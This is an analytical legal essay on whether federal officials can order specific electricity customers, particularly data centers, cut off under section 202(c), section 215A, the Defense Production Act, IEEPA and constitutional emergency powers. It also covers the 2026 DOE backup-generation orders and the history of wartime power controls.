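It is difficult to read section 202(c) as letting the secretary order customers' power shut off. All five measures in the statute (connection, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission) are ways of supplying electricity or making its supply possible. Congress could easily have added a word such as "curtailment" if it had wanted to let the secretary cut customers off. The D.C. Circuit described the section as a way to compel generation or interconnection for a brief time. That case did not concern load shedding, so the description does not settle the question, but a lower court or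 a later panel would probably take it seriously.

State authority over retail service is another obstacle. The department could reuse its argument about power plants, since the Federal Power Act leaves local distribution facilities to the states with the same exception for powers "specifically provided". It would then have to show that the word "delivery" specifically provides for disconnecting a retail customer, which would be difficult to establish from that word alone. Under the Michigan ruling, it would also have to explain why the state could not or would not act.

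Past orders support the same conclusion, though less strongly than it may seem. Nearly all the orders between 2000 and October 2026 were meant to increase supply, and the Congressional Research Service found none that even required a generator to reduce its output. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the department to speed up emergency orders when a grid operator forecasts that it must interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure, apparently so that the secretary can help avoid the interruption. But operators could already cut load themselves, so the absence of shutdown orders may only mean that no secretary needed one.

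Section 202(c) clearly allows the secretary to order scarce power sent where it is most needed, even if that leaves someone else without. An order to disconnect a named customer during a real shortage would be new and open to challenge. The secretary could defend it most easily if that customer's demand was about to bring down the local grid, because she or he could present the cut as the only way to keep delivering power to everyone else.

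When supply is adequate, the secretary has little basis for cutting a customer off. No other customer is waiting for the electricity, so the secretary cannot justify the cut as a delivery to someone else, and there is no "risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply". Before September 2026 a secretary might have tried to bring a dangerous machine under "other causes", but the Michigan ruling requires an emergency, whatever its cause, to concern the supply of power. Like a grid operator, the secretary would need evidence that the machine threatened the grid itself.

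During any war in which the United States is engaged, the secretary can use section 202(c) without finding a shortage. The statute does not specify whether Congress must have declared the war, and Congress last declared one in 1942. A secretary could try to invoke the section during an undeclared conflict, and a court would then have to decide what "war" means.

It is also unclear how far the Michigan ruling would apply in wartime. Its requirement of inadequate supply covers all of section 202(c) if read literally, but the court was interpreting the word "emergency" in a peacetime case. During a war, the secretary could reasonably argue that the requirement does not apply to the war clause.

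Even in wartime, the secretary could choose only from the same five measures. War might make it easier to direct electricity to a weapons factory and leave other customers short. But the secretary would still lack clear authority to switch off a customer whose power nobody else needed, because an order to deliver electricity is not an order to stop delivering it.

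## Can data centers be taken off the grid before other customers?

In January 2026, the Department of Energy began using section 202(c) to reduce what large customers take from the grid. It let grid operators require data centers and other large sites to run their own backup generators, which leaves more grid power for everyone else. The department did not tell utilities to stop delivering electricity, and a data center that complies can keep all its computers on.

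Texas had already given its grid operator a permanent power of this kind over new large sites. PJM, which has far more data centers, tried to write a standing rule and largely failed.

### Secretary Wright's letter and the order to PJM

On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced a plan to let grid operators call on backup generators before declaring EEA 3, the alert level at which they cut firm load. He wrote in a letter to the operators, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (Department of Energy, 2026), that tens of gigawatts of backup generation would otherwise stand idle. An operator that expected an emergency could notify the department "even merely by phone call," and Wright would then decide whether to let it use the generators.

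ERCOT received the first order on January 24. PJM and Duke Energy, a utility that serves much of the Carolinas, received theirs two days later.

In the PJM order, Wright directed PJM and "backup generation resources" to comply, which presumably means whoever owns or runs the generators. The U.S. Department of Energy authorized PJM to direct the generators to run, and also said that the order "requires the operation" of them. This most naturally means that PJM chooses whether to call on a site, and the site's owner or operator must comply once called. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) told customers that compliance was required. The Environmental Protection Agency read the planned orders the same way, in a passage that the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026) quotes.

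The order set no minimum size for a site, but it applied only to sites with backup generation. A large data center without backup generation would have kept its grid power until ordinary load shedding began.

PJM could use the order only during EEA 3 or just before it. The order exempted hospitals, 911 call centers and "other similar facilities." A data center that stores patient records for hospitals could plausibly claim this exemption, and the order did not name anyone to settle such claims. The department later extended the five-day order to February 2.

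### From PJM's control room to the data center

PJM does not deal directly with most data centers. It published a procedure that sends the instruction through the companies that do:

1. The day before an expected shortage, PJM declares EEA 1 and notifies the Department of Energy.
2. PJM calls on customers it pays to reduce their use, appeals to the public and declares EEA 2.
3. PJM takes its remaining emergency steps, except for lowering the network's voltage, which it holds in reserve.
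4. PJM warns the affected transmission owners that it may need backup generators and tells them how much relief it expects.
5. PJM issues the instruction to those transmission owners.
6. The transmission owners work with the distribution utilities and electricity suppliers that serve the sites. Those companies contact the data centers, normally through the customer's usual account representative.
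7. Once the transmission owners report that they have tried to reach the data centers, PJM declares EEA 3 and warns that it may have to shed load.

PJM can run some steps at the same time if conditions worsen quickly. It can also use a similar sequence in a single area when transmission lines there are overloaded.

Once PJM had tried to reach the data centers, it would move on to the last step, ordinary load shedding, even if some sites ignored the call. Joint EDCs (2026), a submission from PJM's distribution utilities, notes that draft revisions to PJM's manual would make sites' ability to switch within 15 minutes a consideration. That is fast enough for a shortage that PJM predicts the day before, but too slow for a sudden collapse in frequency like the one in Texas in 2021, when operators had less than nine minutes to respond.

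Switching too many data centers to backup power at once is also dangerous. In July 2026, a group of them in Northern Virginia made the switch abruptly and on their own, which removed about 3% of electric demand and changed the grid's frequency, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. An operator calling on several gigawatts of backup power would need to stagger the transfers. Sites returning to the grid must also coordinate with their transmission owner.

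Neither the order nor the procedure requires a data center to reduce its computing. The site complies by switching from the grid to its generators, and its machines can run as before for as long as the generators do. In February the department confirmed that emissions and running hours under these orders do not count toward a generator's environmental limits, which removed one constraint on how long the generators can run. The measure works well for a power shortage, but it would not stop a dangerous program running on the site's computers.

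### How the orders changed during 2026

The dates below come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which lists the orders through mid-November. They include extensions.

| Grid operator or utility | When it could call on backup generation | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | January 24–27 | None |
| PJM | January 26–February 2, May 18–20, June 30–July 7, July 14–21, September 1–8, September 17–18, October 13–16 | None as of October 15 |
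| Duke Energy in the Carolinas | January 26–February 3, September 3–8, September 18–21 | None |
| Florida municipal utilities | January 31–February 6 | About 300 MW on February 2 |
| SPP | July 20–21, July 26–August 10 | None as of late July |

The first three orders were similar. ERCOT's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) sought authority over customers that the Department of Energy would identify. The department's *Order No. 202-26-01* instead applied to the same broad categories of site as the PJM order, with the same exemptions. It did not mention transmission owners. The department's *Order No. 202-26-07* applied to Duke and to backup generators in its territory. Duke runs the grid there and sells power to retail customers, so it could contact a data center directly.

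By May, PJM wanted a stronger measure because a heat wave was arriving while many power plants were closed for maintenance. It expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves against a peak of about 135,000 MW. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) wrote on PJM's behalf that the order "should expressly allow" transmission owners and distribution utilities to disconnect data centers from utility power. The sites would then transfer automatically to their generators.

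The Department of Energy granted only part of PJM's request. Its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM call on distribution utilities as well as transmission owners to implement the order "as needed", but it left out PJM's wording that expressly permitted disconnection. A utility could still argue that disconnecting a customer was needed to implement the order, but that argument is harder to make because the department chose not to use PJM's wording.

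PJM came closest to using its authority in early July. Hoplamazian reported that it warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to backup generation within 15 minutes. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) records that conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to act. The order's main operative paragraph no longer named data centers and applied to backup generation of any kind, although its reasoning still focused on large sites.

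The October order came during warm but not extreme weather, when about 61,000 MW of generation was out of service. It was the ninth time that year the department had given PJM this authority, and PJM had still never used it, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026). Souder, who heads system operations at PJM, blamed growing demand from data centers, which hardly falls in mild weather, and the maintenance that plant owners schedule for spring and fall.

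### Where backup generators actually ran

The only use the Department of Energy has publicized was in Florida. On February 2, during a long cold spell, more than 100 local organizations ran about 300 MW of backup generation, according to the department's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. The department mentioned hundreds of Publix grocery stores but no data centers.

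The Florida orders also worked differently. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that three of them allowed owners to run certain generating and backup units at full output despite limits on their emissions. This is evidence that backup generation can help a strained grid, but it does not show that a grid operator can force an unwilling data center to switch to backup power.

The 300 MW was also less than 1% of the 35,000 MW of unused backup generation that the department estimates is available nationwide. Nobody yet knows how much of the rest would start when called on, or how long it would keep running.

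### Texas Senate Bill 6

In June 2025, Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which created a standing power to cut off large electricity users in emergencies. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025) describes it as the first state law of its kind and reports that grid operators elsewhere were considering the idea.

The law's rules on curtailment during load shedding apply to sites of at least 75 MW that connect to the ERCOT grid after December 31, 2025. They don't cover a 60 MW data center, or a 500 MW one that connected in 2024. Critical gas facilities and certain critical industrial customers are also exempt.

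Before a covered site connects, its utility must have a plan for curtailing it when ERCOT orders firm load shedding, and any necessary equipment must be in place. The law does not specify a device, though news coverage often called the requirement a "kill switch". For a data center with its own substation, a breaker that the utility can open remotely would probably be enough.

The law also requires large customers to disclose their on-site backup generation. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used the other resources available through its markets, it can have the utility tell a large customer either to switch to its backup generators or to reduce its load. ERCOT can do this before it starts cutting power to homes. The legislature left the detailed standards to the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

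Senate Bill 6 could hardly have helped during Winter Storm Fern, because almost every large site in Texas had connected before the cutoff date. This may explain why ERCOT needed a federal order in January even though Texas already had a law. The state law will matter more as new sites connect. Its advantages over the federal orders are that it doesn't expire after a few days and that the utility has the means to disconnect a site that doesn't cooperate.

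Even so, a data center cut off from the grid under the Texas law during load shedding can start its generators and keep running.

### PJM's attempt at a standing rule

PJM wanted a permanent arrangement because it expects demand from data centers to grow. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM forecasts that demand will rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and attributes 30,000 MW of that to data centers.

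In August 2025, PJM proposed a class of customers who would not have to pay for generating capacity but would lose power before other large customers in an emergency. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objected that this "exceeds PJM's jurisdiction", according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15*. PJM's independent market monitor doubted that data centers wanting 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, would accept being curtailed. A data center with reliable generators could lose grid power for hours and still meet that target, but a generator failure during those hours could stop its computers.

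A later version applied to large new customers who did not bring matching new generation. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* describes a registry of new customers with at least 50 MW of peak demand, with curtailment possible from June 2027. PJM would have divided the cut among the zones of its grid:

zone's cut = total cut × (zone's new large load without new generation ÷ total of such load)

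If PJM needed to cut 500 MW, a zone with 1,200 MW of this load would have to cut 300 MW, and one with 800 MW would have to cut 200 MW. States and distribution utilities would then decide which retail customers to curtail, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM would have made these cuts before calling on the customers it pays to reduce their demand.

The market monitor argued for a stricter rule, under which data centers without new generation would be subject to curtailment first, without payment (IMM, 2026). This seems fair if a data center's arrival caused the shortage. The case is weaker for a site that connected under the existing rules and has been paying for its capacity like everyone else.

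The Data Center Coalition (2026) preferred to let states and their utilities decide the order in which customers lose power. It did support asking large commercial and industrial customers to reduce their load voluntarily before utilities interrupt homes.

FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, partly because it found that the plan intruded on state authority, even though the plan left the choice of customers to the states. Howland reported that some of the proposals grid operators filed in November concern flexible demand and customers who bring their own capacity. In the meantime, PJM has had to rely on temporary federal orders.

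### Can a federal order bind a retail customer?

The law firm Gibson Dunn takes the view that data centers can be taken off the grid before other customers. Its *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) advises clients that grid operators, with the Department of Energy's approval, can compel the use of private backup power. There are still reasons to doubt this view.

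A data center is not a utility, and its generators normally supply nobody else. The Federal Power Act leaves most control of power plants and local distribution to the states. It also excludes from federal jurisdiction lines that carry electricity only for their owner's use, and the wiring between a data center and its own generators largely fits that description.

The department replies in its orders, which call section 202(c) a "specific grant of authority" over generation, delivery and transmission. The phrase seems meant to invoke the same "specifically provided" exception that the department used to defend keeping the Campbell plant open. The section also lists generation among the things the secretary may require, and it doesn't limit the orders to utilities. A diesel generator generates electricity, so the department has a respectable argument from the text. This argument is stronger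 than the one for ordering a utility to cut a customer off, because these orders do require someone to produce power.

A challenger could answer that the order's real purpose is to make a retail customer stop using the grid, which is a matter for the states. PJM was evidently aware of this problem. In its January notice, it told utilities to implement the order "consistent with law" and anticipated that they might need to align it with state emergency procedures. But running the generator and taking the site off the grid are hard to separate, because many backup generators cannot run in step with the grid and can supply the site only after it has disconnected. If the secretary can order such a generator to run, the order must also include the switch from grid to generator.

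These orders can more easily meet the Michigan ruling's urgency requirement because they last for days, operators request them, and they apply only when load shedding is close. One weakness of the January orders was that they declared an emergency across the continental United States for the whole winter. The May order was narrower, finding an emergency only in PJM's region and only for three days.

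Few data centers have had much reason to test any of this in court. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win", since running generators costs data centers money but avoids outages and bad publicity. But *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported concern that the orders would expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel emissions.

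The law is least certain when a data center refuses to switch. The PJM orders do not specify a penalty, and PJM asked for express power to disconnect, but the department declined to include it. A utility that disconnected the data center anyway would have to rely on the words "as needed" or on its own tariff. Once PJM orders ordinary load shedding, however, the utility no longer needs the secretary's order. The utility usually chooses which circuits to cut, so it could start with the data center that refused, unless state rules or its own load-shedding plan prevent it.

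## What can the President order in a national-security emergency?

The clearest federal authority to order electricity customers cut off is section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015 to protect the grid from attacks and solar storms. The President declares the emergency, and the energy secretary issues the orders. Older statutes give the President powers over industrial supplies, foreign-owned property, communications networks and dams, and some of those powers could be used to stop a site from operating. A President without a suitable statute would have to rely on the Constitution alone, which the Supreme Court made difficult in 1952.

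### What counts as a grid security emergency

Section 215A applies only in a "grid security emergency." The U.S. Code defines this as the occurrence or imminent danger of one of four events, together with a specified effect on protected infrastructure.

| Event | Effect the statute requires |
|---|---|
| A malicious act using electronic communication, such as a cyberattack | The act could disrupt electronic devices or communications networks essential to the infrastructure's reliability, and does disrupt them, with "significant adverse effects" on that reliability |
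| A malicious act using an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics | The same as for a cyberattack |
| A geomagnetic storm, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field | The same as for a cyberattack |
| A direct physical attack on the infrastructure | "Significant adverse effects" on the infrastructure's reliability |

There are two kinds of protected infrastructure. "Critical electric infrastructure" means any part of the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It excludes local distribution lines. "Defense critical electric infrastructure" means any electric infrastructure in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia that serves a facility the secretary has designated as critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing its outside power supply. A local distribution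 line could qualify if it supplies a designated military base that doesn't own or operate it.

A heat wave or a fuel shortage does not qualify as a grid security emergency, however severe. A cyberattack that shuts down a bank but does not affect the grid does not qualify either. The damage need not have happened, because "imminent danger" is enough. Stockton (2018), in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, calls these criteria potentially ambiguous, especially for attacks that have not begun. He thinks the ambiguity is useful because it leaves the President room to act, but he suggests that officials agree among themselves on more detailed criteria, such as whether an attack could cause cascading blackouts.

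The definition does not clearly cover an attack in which hackers switch several large data centers off and on together to destabilize the grid. The hackers would be tampering with customers' equipment, while the statute refers to devices essential to the reliability of the grid. The President would have to argue that the swings in demand also threaten the grid's own control equipment, or that the data centers' controls have become essential to reliability.

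### From the President's determination to the order

The President must identify the emergency in a written directive or determination to the secretary and promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress. The secretary can then act without notice or a hearing. According to the eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), a council of senior Department of Energy officials first recommends measures. If there is time, the department also consults grid companies, FERC, and the Canadian and Mexican authorities. The secretary can replace this procedure with a faster one.

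An order lasts at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, and the statute does not cap the number of renewals. For each renewal, the President must state in writing that the emergency continues or that the measures are still needed. Keeping a site disconnected for 60 days would therefore take the original determination and three more.

A company can ask the department to clarify or reconsider an order, and the secretary may suspend the order in the meantime. If the secretary refuses, the company has to go through the same slow process to reach court as under section 202(c), and the first order can expire before the department has to answer.

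The consequences for a company that disobeys are less clear. The department's regulations let the secretary seek enforcement under any available authority, but the department declined to specify which authorities those are when it published the rule in the Federal Register (2018). Stockton assumes that the department can punish utilities that refuse.

No President appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody has tested these procedures on a real order.

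### What the secretary could order

Section 202(c) lists the measures the secretary can order, but section 215A allows whatever "emergency measures" the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the protected infrastructure. Load shedding fits that wording easily, since operators already use it for this purpose.

Stockton expects different measures at different stages of an attack. If one is imminent, the secretary might order utilities to staff emergency centers and run more power plants, which would cost customers little if the attack never came. During an attack, the secretary might order load shedding, cutting off some customers to keep power flowing to military bases, major hospitals and city water systems. Afterward, the secretary might decide which damaged transformers utilities should replace first. Stockton argues that government officials, and ultimately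 the President, should take responsibility for choosing who loses power. He also wants the department and utilities to draft model orders in advance, because an order improvised during an attack could be technically impossible or make the grid less stable.

The secretary could probably use the same authority to cut off power to a particular customer. Suppose intruders are using servers in a Virginia data center to attack PJM's control systems. Once the President declared an emergency, the secretary could order the transmission owner to open the breakers at the site's substation. This would be the strongest basis in federal law for cutting off one data center, because the statute explicitly covers cyberattacks and does not require a shortage of electricity.

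The data center's generators could keep the servers running, so the secretary might also need authority over the site itself.

### Is a data center a "user" of the grid?

The secretary's orders can bind NERC, its regional entities, and any "owner, user, or operator" of the protected infrastructure. The statute does not define "user," and it is uncertain whether the orders can bind data centers.

In ordinary English, a site that draws 200 MW from a major transmission line is using that line. The industry's reliability rules already treat distribution utilities as users for the same reason. In July 2026, FERC instructed that the companies responsible for the largest computing sites must register under those rules, which suggests that it would accept a similar argument for data centers.

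Stockton, by contrast, writes in his summary that the secretary can issue these orders "only to power companies," although he later acknowledges that the department or the courts may have to define the terms. The statute's cost-recovery provision gives his narrower reading some support, because it refers to electricity or services "sold by such owners, operators, or users," and most data centers do not sell electricity. A court might also doubt that Congress intended the ordinary meaning of "user," which could cover almost every household in the country.

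A data center connected directly to a major transmission line is probably a user of the bulk-power system, though a court could reasonably disagree. The argument is weaker for a data center on a local distribution line, because the bulk-power system excludes local distribution. Even if the secretary can issue a binding order to the data center, the order must still protect the grid.

### Other statutes a President might try

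Five other statutes come up in discussions of presidential emergency power.

| Statute | Trigger | Reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The President judges it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Contracts, materials, services and facilities | Suited to shortages; expires unless Congress renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad | Property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest | Does not reach purely American property |
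| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclamation of war or a threat of war; for radio, other national emergencies also count | Closing or taking control of communications facilities | Does not mention electricity supply |
| Federal Power Act, section 16 | A written presidential order that the safety of the United States demands it | Hydroelectric projects that hold a federal license | Does not reach other power plants or the general grid |
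| Stafford Act | Usually a governor's request for federal help | Federal agencies and disaster aid | No general power to command private companies |

None of them expressly authorizes disconnecting an electricity customer. For most, the question is whether a President could achieve the same result another way.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to put defense needs ahead of civilian ones. Under the Act, a priority order makes a company fill certain contracts before others. The government rates orders, and work with a higher rating goes first (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*). A utility with too little power for everyone might have to supply an ammunition factory before an office park.

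An allocation order goes further by controlling how companies distribute or use a resource. The Department of Energy's regulations under the Act allow directives that prohibit the use of particular materials, services or facilities. In principle, such a directive could bind a data center as well as its utility. But the regulations reserve allocation for when supplies cannot otherwise meet defense needs. If electricity is plentiful, cutting off a data center does not give the military anything it lacks. A President might have a better argument for allocating the data center's computing capacity to defense work, but only if the military was short of computing. That order would displace whatever else was running there.

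The original Act also let the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The group also reports lapses in the rest of the Act in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025.

The Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers may have expired on September 30, 2026, the date that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives for all but a few of the Act's provisions. The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years. In September, Congress passed a stopgap law that funds the government and extends several expiring authorities until December 11, but *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) does not list the Defense Production Act among them.

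The administration has continued to use the Act. In early September, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each exercise some of its energy powers independently (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). On October 8, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Later that month, the President invoked the Act again (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The administration evidently believes at least part of the Act survives. But the October measures were meant to expand oil production and refining, so they are weak evidence about the power to allocate electricity.

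### Foreign-owned property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) dates from 1977, and Presidents use it mainly for economic sanctions. It may be more useful than the electricity statutes against a dangerous machine, because it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A President could forbid a foreign company to operate its servers in the United States, whether they ran on grid power or generators. The President might also be able to forbid a utility to supply those servers, because the sale of power would be a transaction involving foreign property.

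The statute requires a foreign interest, so in a colocation data center the President could probably reach a foreign tenant's servers but not an American tenant's. The statute also protects the exchange of information, and federal judges relied on that protection in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The operator of a data center that hosts a social network could raise a similar objection.

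In February 2026, the Supreme Court limited the statute in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the statute's power to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this did not include the power to tax, partly because Congress had listed many specific powers without mentioning tariffs. That reasoning is less of a problem for an order to stop using foreign-owned computers, because the listed powers include prohibiting the use of property.

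The justices disagreed about the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims an extraordinary power. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt. *The President and the Power Grid* presents this as the Court's position, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The other three in the majority found the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation gave the same answer. Under either approach, a President would have difficulty using a vague phrase to claim a general power to shut off electricity.

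### Communications networks and dams

Section 706 of the Communications Act is unusual because it expressly authorizes closing private facilities. During a war or threat of war, the President can close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include much of the equipment that carries internet traffic.

A President could therefore argue that the section allows closing a data center's network connections. The argument that every server in the building is a communications facility is weaker, because many servers mainly perform calculations. Disconnecting the network might be enough if the danger was an attack on computers elsewhere, but it would leave the servers running. Outside a war or threat of war, the President can use the section to close radio stations but not wired networks.

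Section 16 of the Federal Power Act lets the United States take possession of a licensed hydroelectric project, operate it for as long as the President considers necessary, and then return it. The government could stop the project from generating. But on an interconnected grid, other plants would normally replace its power, so taking over a dam is a poor way to cut off a particular customer. It might work if the customer depended on that dam alone.

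### What declaring an emergency does

Declaring a national emergency does not by itself give the President control of the electricity system. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets rules for using emergency powers that Congress has granted in other laws. The President must name the provisions he or she intends to use. The declaration lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

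When President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, he told agencies to "identify and exercise any lawful emergency authorities available to them." The declaration gave those agencies no authority over power plants or utilities that Congress had not already provided. Sections 215A and 202(c) each have their own trigger and do not require a declaration under the 1976 Act.

The Stafford Act helps the President coordinate an emergency response but does not give the President general power over utilities. In an emergency, the President can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers to support state and local efforts. For example, the government could supply generators to hospitals without electricity. It would need authority under another law to order a utility to disconnect a customer.

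### Acting without a statute

The leading case on presidential orders without statutory backing is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the troops needed steel and that the Constitution gave him the authority to maintain the supply. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

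Courts now rely more on the concurring opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories.

| What Congress has done | The President's power | An order to cut power |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | Load shedding under section 215A during a cyberattack on the grid |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Cutting off an American data center that endangers the public but not the grid, if Congress has left the matter open |
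| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | The same order, if Congress meant its electricity statutes to be the only federal emergency powers of this kind |

The hardest case is therefore an order that no statute clearly covers, because a court would have to decide what Congress's silence means. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and, in 1947, had rejected a proposal to authorize plant seizures.

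A challenger could make a similar argument about electricity. Congress wrote section 202(c) for supply problems and section 215A for threats to the grid, and attached conditions to both. It left most control of local service to the states. It also let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire. A President who cut off a customer without meeting any of these conditions would arguably be bypassing them.

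The government could reply that Congress has never considered and rejected a power to disconnect a dangerous machine. When legislators set rules for droughts and sabotage, they did not necessarily forbid action against a danger they had not imagined. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a President's suspension of legal claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it, partly because the Court inferred from related statutes that Congress accepted such actions. But the Court emphasized in 2026 how narrow that decision was, and the dispute with Iran concerned foreign relations, where Presidents usually have more freedom.

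The second category seems to fit a new danger better. Jackson thought outcomes in that category would depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory. A court would probably tolerate a six-hour disconnection to prevent imminent deaths more readily than one that continued for weeks while Congress was able to meet. The third category fits better if the President is simply trying to avoid a statute's limits, for example by keeping a section 215A order in force after 15 days without making a new determination.

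### Repelling a sudden attack

Presidents have a stronger constitutional argument when the country is under attack. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed giving Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, so that the President could still repel sudden attacks. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered before Congress met. The Court reasoned that a President faced with invasion must respond without waiting for legislation. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also recognizes the President's power to use the armed forces after an attack on the United States.

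Suppose a foreign military has taken control of computers in an American data center and is using them to disable air defenses. The attack may do its damage within minutes. If the President can order a missile strike on the attackers abroad, it would be strange if the President could not also order the data center's power cut.

This example is the argument's strongest case, but it still faces serious objections. The power to repel attacks is mainly a power to direct the armed forces, and in *Youngstown* the Court refused to extend the President's military authority to private industry at home, even in wartime. Sending federal personnel to disable the machines would be closer to the traditional power than ordering a utility to do it. The power would last only as long as the attack left no time to go to Congress, and it would not cover an industrial accident or a malfunctioning machine, because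 neither is an attack.

Jackson also suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they knew that such powers tend to produce emergencies. A President who could define any dangerous use of electricity as an attack would have almost unlimited authority over who received it. In section 215A, Congress has already provided a fast procedure for responding to attacks on the grid, so a President who bypassed it in such a case would find it hard to claim necessity.

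A utility would have to decide whether to comply long before a court considered these questions. It might receive a presidential order that cited no statute, with a few minutes to act and none of the legal protection that section 215A gives companies that obey. Many utilities would probably cut the power if the attack was obvious, but if the danger was disputed, a utility would have good reason to ask which law required it to act.

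## How did Washington control electric power in wartime?

During both world wars, federal officials ordered factories and shops to use less fuel or electricity. By 1942 they could limit how many kilowatts a factory took from the grid and cut off a customer that disobeyed. The wartime statutes that gave them this authority have since lapsed. Section 202(c) is still in force, but when the Southeast ran short of power in 1941, the agency then responsible for it only recommended that customers cut back.

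### The First World War

Britain, France and Russia placed so many orders with American factories that by 1915, two years before the United States entered World War I, the area around Buffalo and Niagara Falls had no spare electricity. Pittsburgh also ran out of spare electricity, and *The President and the Power Grid* describes rolling blackouts across the industrial belt. Most power systems served a single city or district, so a utility that ran short usually could not get power from elsewhere.

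No federal agency yet regulated electricity sales, and the Wilson administration controlled electricity use mainly by controlling coal. The Food and Fuel Control Act of 1917 gave the President broad authority over fuel, which he exercised through the Fuel Administration. Besides ordering heatless Mondays, the agency closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days in January 1918 and made businesses turn off advertising signs on certain nights. These orders applied directly to users, but the agency's authority was over fuel, so it had little control over hydroelectric plants. At Niagara, the War Department instead requisitioned the local power company's output, which deprived a paper mill of its water and led to a long dispute over compensation.

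The War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, wanted more direct control. It asked Congress to let the President centralize control of existing power systems and develop new plants. Congress did not pass the bill, H.R. 12776.

In 1919 the Secretary of War asked Colonel Charles Keller to find out what had gone wrong. Keller's report, published in 1921, concluded that some districts had used up their supply while generating capacity elsewhere sat idle. He recommended a wider mix of power sources and, above all, lines to connect the regions.

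Congress had Keller's report in mind when it wrote section 202(c) in 1935. Keller had found that electricity was stranded away from where it was needed, and the section gave the government a way to move it. A Senate committee called the new authority temporary and "designed to avoid a repetition of the conditions during the last war." The committee was also thinking of droughts, probably including one that had caused shortages in California from 1918 to 1920. This history helps explain why the section lists ways to supply electricity but none to withhold it.

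### The southeastern shortage of 1941

President Roosevelt began preparing for another wartime power shortage well before the United States entered the Second World War. In *Letter of Appointment to a Committee on Supplying Electric Power*, Roosevelt (1938) asked officials for solutions, including draft legislation, so he apparently doubted that existing law was enough. Two years later, in *Letter on Electric Power in the Event of War Emergency*, Roosevelt (1940) told the Federal Power Commission to work with the industry to plan the "curtailment of less essential loads."

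The shortage came in 1941, when rainfall in the Southeast was half its normal level and the water in some of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reservoirs was down 60%. The magazine Time reported that Atlanta had already stopped playing baseball at night and that Leland Olds, the Commission's chairman, expected the region to be 1,000 MW short before the end of the year. The Commission began working with Commonwealth & Southern, a large utility company, on a rationing system that would start on June 16.

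That June, the Commission issued a "Recommendation for Curtailment of the Use of Electric Energy in the Southeastern States." It found an emergency "resulting from a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" for defense production. Those words closely follow section 202(c), so the Commission evidently believed this was the kind of emergency the section requires.

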